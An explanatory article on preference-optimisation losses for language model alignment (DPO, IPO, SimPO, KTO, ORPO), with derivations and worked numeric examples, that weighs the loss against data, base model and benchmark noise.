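# Does the choice of preference-optimisation loss matter as much as the data and the base model in aligning language models?

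## What are the loss, the preference data and the base model in alignment training?

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that begins once a model can write fluent text and respond to questions. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better, and adjust the model to make it more likely to write answers like the better one. They use this stage to make models more helpful, safer and easier to talk to.

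Training a model on comparisons requires a loss function, a formula that measures how badly the model currently does on the data. Training changes the model to lower that number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the DPO loss, which fits in a few lines of code and needs neither the second network nor the reinforcement-learning loop that the standard method required at the time. Other researchers soon began to alter the formula. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) puts the number of variants above 20, and new ones are still appearing. *LSC-DPO* (October 2026) reports a higher win rate than DPO for a version that regulates one coefficient of the loss during training.

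These papers rarely test their losses on the same models and tasks. The DPO paper used models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. The *LSC-DPO* experiments used Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on a dialogue dataset and a chat benchmark. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports results for Mistral-7B on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests. If one variant gains three points in one setting and another gains two in a different setting, nobody can tell which loss is better, or whether the loss contributed much to either gain. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this complaint about the whole field in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, because the data, algorithms and evaluations all differed from paper to paper.

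In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls the choice of algorithm "far less important than the initial model and the data used". He is also one of Ivison's co-authors, so the two sources are not independent. Whether he is right matters for budgets, because an engineer can implement a new loss in an afternoon, while Lambert describes a contract for human preference data worth about $500,000 as a smaller one. Developers still use DPO and its close relatives, including for the open 2025 models Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 (Lambert, *Lecture 6*).

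### From raw text to a labelled pair

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers train a randomly initialised network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is the base model. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

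Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of that gap. It applies the same next-token objective to examples of prompts with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million. SFT is limited because it gives the model answers to imitate but doesn't show it which answers to avoid.

Each training record in preference data consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For example, a prompt in Lambert's book asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen answer opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The rejected answer opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which breaks the rule with its first word.

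Lambert generated both poems with GPT-4.5-Preview, once with the rule in the prompt and once without it, so this label needed no human judge. Most labels are less clear-cut. If the prompt asked only for a poem about an optimistic goldfish, there would be no right answer, and the label would depend on which poem a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user of a chat site or, very often now, another language model.

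### Learning from the pair with a reward model

Both the older method and DPO rest on the same account of where labels come from, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that a judge picks the higher-scoring answer more often the further apart the scores are:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

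The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If poem A has a score of 2 and poem B a score of 1, the model predicts that a judge picks A about 73% of the time. Adding ten to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

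The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), estimates the scores explicitly. Developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a layer that outputs one number, to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the whole set of pairs. Then the language model writes fresh goldfish poems, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raises the probability of the high scorers. The aim of this second phase is

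$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes the answer $y$ when given the prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this difference.

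Without the penalty, training would push the model towards whatever text scores highest. A reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data, and on other text it may well score some gibberish above any poem. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since the model might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer.

PPO keeps four networks in memory at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates the expected reward (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). A later algorithm, GRPO, replaces the value model with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Developers mostly use GRPO for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so they don't need a learned reward model either.

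### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Turn the maximisation into a minimisation and divide by $\beta$, and the quantity to minimise is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Apart from a term that does not depend on $\pi$, this is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and a reweighted copy of the reference model. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is that reweighted copy:

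$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescaled using the constant $Z(x)$ so that the total is 1. A smaller $\beta$ increases the effect of score differences. Poem A scores one more than poem B, so the optimal model raises A's probability relative to B's by a factor of about 2.7 with $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 with $\beta = 0.1$.

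This solution is useless as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could conceivably write. But one can rearrange the equation to give the score in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two scores matters there, and both answers belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is the probability of each label in terms of the language model alone. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, with $\theta$ its adjustable parameters, and choose $\theta$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

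$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average is now over a fixed set of preference pairs, and the score is $s_\theta$, which Rafailov and colleagues call an implicit reward. Computing $s_\theta$ requires only the two language models, so there is no need to train a reward model or sample answers during training.

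At the first step of training on the goldfish pair, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the same network, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that after some training the log-probability of poem A has risen by 2 and that of poem B has fallen by 5. The gap inside $\sigma$ is then 0.7 and the loss is about 0.40. Each update raises A and lowers B, with a weight that has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.33, so pairs that the model already orders correctly count for less. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of A had *fallen* by 2 and that of B by 9.

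DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the data determine the scores. They can still produce different models, because real training uses a finite set of pairs and stops short of any optimum. The loss and the data are also not cleanly separate, even in the original paper. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues set out, both answers in each pair come from the reference model. They recognised that people would rather reuse public datasets, and where the model behind a dataset is not available, they recommend first fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen answers to reduce the mismatch. The goldfish poems came from GPT-4.5, so a developer who uses them to train a small Llama model is already outside the conditions that the loss was designed for.

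### What can vary besides the loss

In this comparison, the loss means the formula and its coefficients, such as $\beta$. At least four other factors can change a result.

Preference data has three parts that can change separately: the prompts, the answers and the labels. Ivison and colleagues compared 14 public datasets, which ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 examples and drew on paid annotators, web votes and language models. Two of these were versions of UltraFeedback that had the same 60,908 examples and differed only in how they were labelled. One version took its labels from a single overall score for each answer, and the other from an average of scores for separate qualities such as helpfulness.

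The starting model is the checkpoint from which preference training begins. It belongs to a family (such as Llama, Qwen or Mistral), has a given number of parameters, and has usually been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The base model is the network before any fine-tuning. Most experiments hold the starting model fixed, not just the base model. Ivison and colleagues, for instance, began from Tülu 2 13B, which is Llama 2 after fine-tuning on instructions.

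Training methods also differ in where the answers come from. In offline training, the answers come from a fixed dataset, whoever wrote them. In online training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and something scores them. On-policy answers come from the model in training or a very recent copy of it, though Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the same family of models. A developer can also sample answers once from the starting model, label them, and then train offline. The source of the answers complicates comparisons between DPO and PPO. Even when both start from the same preference data, as in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO also learns from answers it generates during training, so the comparison changes both the loss and the source of the answers.

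The last factor is the training budget, which covers computing power and the effort spent on finding good settings. DPO's history shows how much the settings can matter. The paper appeared in May 2023, but by Lambert's account no clearly influential model used the method until the autumn, when the developers of Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 got strong results from it. They used the same formula but had found that it needed an unusually low learning rate, the number that sets the size of each update.

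### The benchmarks

Six tests recur in this literature, and three rely on a judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and for each one a GPT-4 model chooses between the tested model's answer and one from GPT-4 Turbo. Papers report the raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. Arena-Hard is similar but uses 500 harder prompts, taken from a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. TL;DR summarisation uses Reddit posts, and the judge typically compares the model's summary with one written by a person.

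The other three benchmarks have answers that a program can check. IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems and is scored by the final number. MATH is also scored by the final answer, but its problems come from school mathematics competitions and are much harder.

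## How do the preference losses differ, and what do they share?

The DPO loss depends on each preference pair through one number, the margin. It measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one:

$$\rho_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

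In this notation, the DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta)$. Some later losses keep the margin and apply a different function to it. Others compute the margin differently or do not use pairs.

An invented pair of answers makes the formulas easier to compare. The chosen answer has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −40 under the model in training and −42 under the reference model. The rejected answer has 60 tokens and a log-probability of −61 under the model in training and −60 under the reference. Training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected answer's by 1, so the margin is 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55.

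### The DPO gradient

The gradient of a loss is its slope with respect to each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho_\theta)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The term in brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\rho_\theta)$ is the pair's weight, which is 0.43 in the example. The weight would be 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −30, which the model has learned the wrong way round, and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of +30.

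*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits this gradient into a positive part for the chosen answer and a negative part for the rejected one. Within each pair, DPO gives both parts the same weight and has no setting for weighting one more heavily. Because the probabilities of both answers depend on the same model parameters, the two parts interfere with each other, and the chosen answer can end up less probable than it began even while the margin grows.

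### Four alternatives and the problems they address

**IPO** (Identity Preference Optimization) is a response to overfitting. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two answers, one of which people always prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite gap between the scores, so the model that minimises the DPO loss never writes the losing answer, whatever the value of $\beta$. Real data can easily show a unanimous preference even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, three votes will all favour it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF overfits less because its separate reward model never reaches those infinite scores, which keeps the final model closer to the reference.

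Their remedy is to give the margin a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(\rho_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ ($\tau$ in the IPO paper), the target is 5, so the example pair has a loss of $(3-5)^2 = 4$. Beyond 5 the loss rises again, which pulls the model back. The 4 and DPO's 0.55 are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show which loss the model fits better.

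IPO has a finite target because it replaces the unbounded Bradley-Terry score with a probability. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives an optimum in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{p/\beta}$, where $p$ is the average chance that the answer beats an alternative. Two answers' values of $p$ can differ by at most 1, so $\beta$ still limits how far the model moves from the reference even when every label agrees.

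IPO sets its target relative to the reference model, so a model can reach zero IPO loss and still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer exceeds that for the preferred answer by more than $1/(2\beta)$.

**SimPO** (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had two objections to it. It takes up memory and computing time, and it plays no part when the finished model writes text. A model can have a healthy DPO margin on a pair and still find the rejected answer more probable. After DPO training, Meng and colleagues found that the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of their training pairs. Their loss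 uses that average directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score has to exceed the rejected one's. Dividing by length matters because every additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability. Without the division, a long chosen answer would start with a much lower score than a short rejected one, and training would inflate its probability to compensate. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model wrote longer and worse answers.

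In the example pair, the two totals are 21 apart (−40 against −61), but nearly all of that gap comes from the rejected answer's 20 extra tokens. Per token, the chosen answer averages −1.000 and the rejected one −1.017. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, close to the ranges Meng and colleagues recommend, the scaled gap is 0.04, far short of 1.6, and the loss is about 1.75. SimPO also does not account for progress since the start of training. The rejected answer was ahead by 0.05 per token under the reference model, and training has already put the chosen answer ahead. The SimPO factor that corresponds to DPO's weight of 0.43 is 0.83, so SimPO treats the pair as mostly unlearned, while DPO treats it as partly learned.

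**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) removes the need for pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argue that comparisons are scarce and expensive, whereas a plain record of whether an answer was good or bad is easier to collect. They took the shape of their loss from prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. With $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for a single answer, the loss is

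$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big] & \text{if the answer is good}\\ \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))\big] & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model. The training code estimates it roughly by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With both weights at 1, $z_0 = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen answer in the example has a loss of 0.45 and the rejected answer has a loss of 0.48, both down from 0.5.

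KTO's curve is flat at both ends, so an answer labelled good has almost no effect on the update if the model has made it very improbable. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs with the most negative margins. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's flat ends as protection against wrong labels, but concede that KTO may also ignore difficult examples that matter. When they replaced the curve with a DPO-style logarithm, the score on GSM8K fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. That is a large effect for a change of shape, though it comes from one starting model trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback.

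**ORPO** (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from a dialogue dataset, and found that the rejected answers became more probable too. They therefore added a term that pushes the rejected answers down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

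Here $p_\theta$ is the average probability per token (a geometric mean), and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. The first term is the fine-tuning loss. In the example, $p_\theta$ is 0.368 for the chosen answer and 0.362 for the rejected one, so the two are again nearly tied and $-\log\sigma$ of the gap is 0.68. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the total loss is 1.07, including 0.07 from the preference term. At that setting, ORPO mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen answer and only mildly penalises the rejected one.

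### Four choices behind the formulas

| Loss | Reference model | Length normalisation | Shape of the penalty | Pairwise or pointwise | Loss on the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | logistic | pairwise | 0.55 |
| IPO | yes | no | squared, with a target | pairwise | 4 |
| SimPO | no | yes | logistic, shifted by $\gamma$ | pairwise | 1.75 |
| KTO | yes | no | flat at both ends | pointwise | 0.45 and 0.48 |
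| ORPO | no | yes | logistic on odds | pairwise, plus an SFT term | 1.07 |

Most of these choices can be recombined. *RainbowPO* (2024), for example, breaks ORPO down into the lack of a reference model, a length-normalised probability, an SFT term and an odds ratio. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that SimPO is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every token the same probability. Under such a model, all answers have the same average log-probability, so it cancels when they are compared. They also show that ORPO's preference term already contains a part that raises the probability of the chosen answer, so the separate SFT term can move to an earlier training stage.

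The pairwise and pointwise losses respond differently when the log-probabilities of both answers change by the same amount. If both fell by a further 40 in the example, the margin would still be 3, and the DPO and IPO losses wouldn't change. With $z_0$ still at zero, KTO's loss on the chosen answer would rise from 0.45 to 0.98, and its loss on the rejected answer would fall from 0.48 to 0.02.

Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that this difference matters when a model has limited capacity. Answers to some prompts score higher on average than answers to others, regardless of which answer to each prompt is better. Pointwise losses, unlike pairwise ones, push the model to change these averages, which may leave it less capacity for pairs that are hard to rank. The argument applies to fixed preference datasets, and they tested it on four pointwise losses that did not include KTO.

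### Why many losses agree early and part later

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference training as a classification problem in which the model has to say which of two answers won. Statisticians have many loss functions for classification, and any suitable convex function $f$ gives a preference loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\rho_\theta)\big]$$

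The logistic function $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ gives DPO, and the squared function $f(z) = (z-1)^2$ gives IPO. The hinge function $f(z) = \max(0, 1-z)$ gives the core of SLiC, another offline method from 2023. Tang and colleagues listed three more classification losses that nobody had yet used for this purpose. SimPO, KTO and ORPO fall outside the family as written, because they don't depend on $\rho_\theta$ alone.

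Margins start at zero, and while they are small a smooth $f$ is close to the first terms of its Taylor series:

$$f(\beta\rho_\theta) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho_\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho_\theta^2$$

The first term is a constant, so it has no effect on training. The second raises the margin on every pair, since Tang and colleagues require $f'(0)$ to be negative. Two losses can differ in this term only by a constant factor, and a change of learning rate can compensate for that. The third term penalises large margins in either direction, which keeps the model near the reference. For DPO the expansion is $0.693 - 0.5\,\beta\rho_\theta + 0.125\,(\beta\rho_\theta)^2$. At the example's margin of 3 it gives 0.554, which agrees with the exact loss to three decimal places.

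The approximation fails once margins are large. The table below shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up when $\beta = 0.1$, as a multiple of its push at the first step. IPO uses its original target margin of 5.

| Margin | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.62 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.24 | −3 | 0 |

At a margin of 3, DPO, IPO and SLiC all still push the margin up. By 8, IPO is pushing it back down, and by 20 SLiC has stopped pushing while DPO still pushes it up, though more weakly. A DPO model therefore tends to drift further from the reference model than an IPO model with the same $\beta$, and needs a larger $\beta$ to stay as close.

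Comparing values of $\beta$ across papers requires some care because papers scale IPO differently. Tang and colleagues use a target margin of $1/\beta$, twice the original. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses $(z-1/2)^2$, which keeps the original target but multiplies the loss by $\beta^2$.

Tang and colleagues also checked the theory on a summarisation task. They trained models with all six losses over a range of $\beta$, saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 20,000, and had an 11-billion-parameter preference model judge the summaries. Performance rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. All six losses reached similar peaks at similar KL divergences. The best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared loss and a truncated version of it, and about 10 for most of the others. If the six had been compared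 at a single $\beta$, much of the best one's lead would have come from the choice of $\beta$.

### Where DPO would finish

The expansion describes the beginning of training. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out the end point that DPO would reach if it minimised its loss completely. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of chosen answers to a prompt in the dataset, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ the distribution of rejected ones. Their Theorem 4.3 gives the optimal model as

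$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. Two answers, $a$ and $b$, are enough to show why it holds. Under independence, $a$ beats $b$ in the data with frequency $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ beats $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The logistic loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the log of the ratio of these frequencies. That log equals $\log(\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a))$ minus the same expression for $b$, so each answer's score is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ for that answer, up to a constant. In DPO the score is also $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and setting the two expressions equal gives the theorem.

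In the formula, the data determine which answers gain or lose probability, according to how much more often each appears as chosen than as rejected, and $\beta$ determines how far the model moves from the reference in that direction. If an answer is three times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, its reference probability is multiplied by 3 when $\beta = 1$ and by 59,049 when $\beta = 0.1$, before rescaling. When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the optimal model reproduces the distribution of chosen answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, a claim they also test in experiments.

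Independence is a strong assumption, because in real data the label comes from comparing the two answers in the pair. If a dataset compares only $a$ and $b$, and $a$ wins 80% of the time, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is 4 for $a$ and 1/4 for $b$. With $\beta = 1$, the theorem then predicts that the model will favour $a$ over $b$ by an extra factor of 16. The true optimum of the DPO loss shifts the model in the same direction, but only by a factor of 4.

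Pan and colleagues stress that their result doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, but the independence they assume implies it, because it makes the log-odds of every comparison a difference between two scores. Real preferences may not have this property. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, scores that fit both facts imply that A beats C 88% of the time. If people prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores can match all three numbers, even though everyone agrees on the order.

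In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) separate this kind of error from errors due to limited data or a small model, and prove that a larger model doesn't remove it. The limit on what scores can represent also applies to other losses built on score differences, though how much error it causes depends on the loss.

### Finite data and long training

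Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, so each observed preference is 0% or 100%. Wills and colleagues note that when a preference is certain, the best prediction is infinite log-odds. If a model can rank every training pair correctly, DPO therefore has no finite optimum, while IPO still has a finite target margin. DPO's margins can grow for as long as training runs, so the resulting model depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and $\beta$.

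Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the IPO paper's toy problem of three possible answers and three pairs, in which the first answer wins both of its comparisons and the second beats the third. Under the logistic loss, the model's probability for the first answer keeps rising towards 1, while the squared and hinge losses stop it earlier. Tang and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much for language models, because real preferences are almost never unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues would reply that a small sample can look unanimous even when the underlying preferences are not. Whether the difference matters for a particular model probably depends on how long the model trains and on whether similar pairs in the data have conflicting labels, which would keep the margins down.

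The theory is firmer for short training runs. Im and Li prove a bound on how often a trained model misranks new pairs when some of the labels are wrong, and the same bound covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. The choice of loss affects how long into training the guarantee holds, which is shorter for losses with more curvature and for larger $\beta$. The proof assumes, for simplicity, that each answer is a single token, and it covers how the model ranks answers, not the quality of what it writes.

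Even if two offline losses produce the same margins on every training pair, the resulting models can differ on any answer outside the dataset, because the penalty in the GPO expansion applies only to answers in the dataset. By contrast, Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL penalty in RLHF equals that of the same squared penalty applied to answers the model generates itself. They found that with a small $\beta$, the two penalties soon stopped changing together.

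## What would show that one factor matters more than another?

Only experiments can show how much the mathematical differences between losses affect a trained model. Anyone who ranks the loss against the data or the base model has to choose how much to vary each one, and that choice alone can determine the ranking.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* attributes about 50 points on GSM8K to model size, about 9 to online rather than offline training, and about 1 to the loss. But the size comparison runs from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, while most of the losses are small changes to DPO. A developer choosing between models of 7 and 8 billion parameters would probably gain far less than 50 points. The paper's 20 losses also span nearly 16 points from best to worst, so the 1-point figure applies only to someone who has already ruled out the bad ones.

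A fairer comparison would vary each factor over the options a developer might seriously consider, which differ between developers. If a company can only afford to run a 7-billion-parameter model, it can't benefit from a 50-point gain that requires a larger one, and the choice of loss may be one of the few things it can still change.

### Interactions and cost

Even with sensible ranges, a factor may not have a single effect. Suppose a developer trains one starting model with two losses on two datasets and gets these (invented) win rates:

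| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss A | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Loss B | 54% | 58% | 56% |
| Average | 52% | 59% | |

The main effect of a factor is the difference between its averages, which is 7 points for the data and 1 point for the loss. The 1-point figure understates how much the loss matters, because loss B is 4 points ahead on dataset 1 and 2 points behind on dataset 2, and these gaps partly cancel in the average. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. A developer who tested both losses on dataset 1, chose B and later switched to dataset 2 would end up with the worse loss.

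An experiment that varies one factor at a time can't show whether that factor's effect depends on the others. Most comparisons of losses use one dataset and one starting model, so they measure the effect of the loss only in that setting.

A second way to compare factors is by the cost of each gain, which can reverse their ranking. If a $500,000 contract for human preference data raises a model's win rate by five points, each point costs $100,000. A new loss that adds one point for an afternoon's work has a fifth of the effect but costs far less per point. But the cost of finding that loss also counts. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 100 training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 30 GPU-hours, or $90 at the paper's rate of $3 an hour. At 7 billion parameters, a single DPO run took about 6 GPU-hours, so 100 runs would cost about $1,800.

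Average cost per point can also mislead. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO gained 17.9 points in 0.33 GPU-hours, and a version of GRPO gained 26.8 points in 2.8. DPO used less than a fifth as many GPU-hours per point, but the extra 8.9 points from GRPO cost only about $7, which most developers would pay. The useful figure is the cost of the next point, which will be different at another scale.

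### Noise from the test questions

A benchmark score is an estimate based on a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the benchmark's designers could have used. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions marked right or wrong, the standard error, which measures the typical distance between the observed score and the score on that larger set, is

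$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or roughly 47.3% to 52.7%. If the errors of two such models are independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The last column below gives the gap that two models near 50% would need for significance at the 5% level under this assumption.

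| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error at 50% | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 9.1 | 25.3 |

(AIME is an American mathematics competition. The figures for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard treat every verdict as a plain win or loss.)

These thresholds are stricter than necessary, because two models tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong. Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question and computing the standard error of the differences. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed on GSM8K falls from 3.8 points to 2.7.

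Averaging several answers to each question also lets researchers detect smaller differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model answering the same question differently each time. The second kind is usually larger, and averaging reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the simplest test to detect the difference, by 8 for a paired test, and by only 2 to 4 for a paired test on averaged answers. These gains require no new questions, but researchers must keep the individual results.

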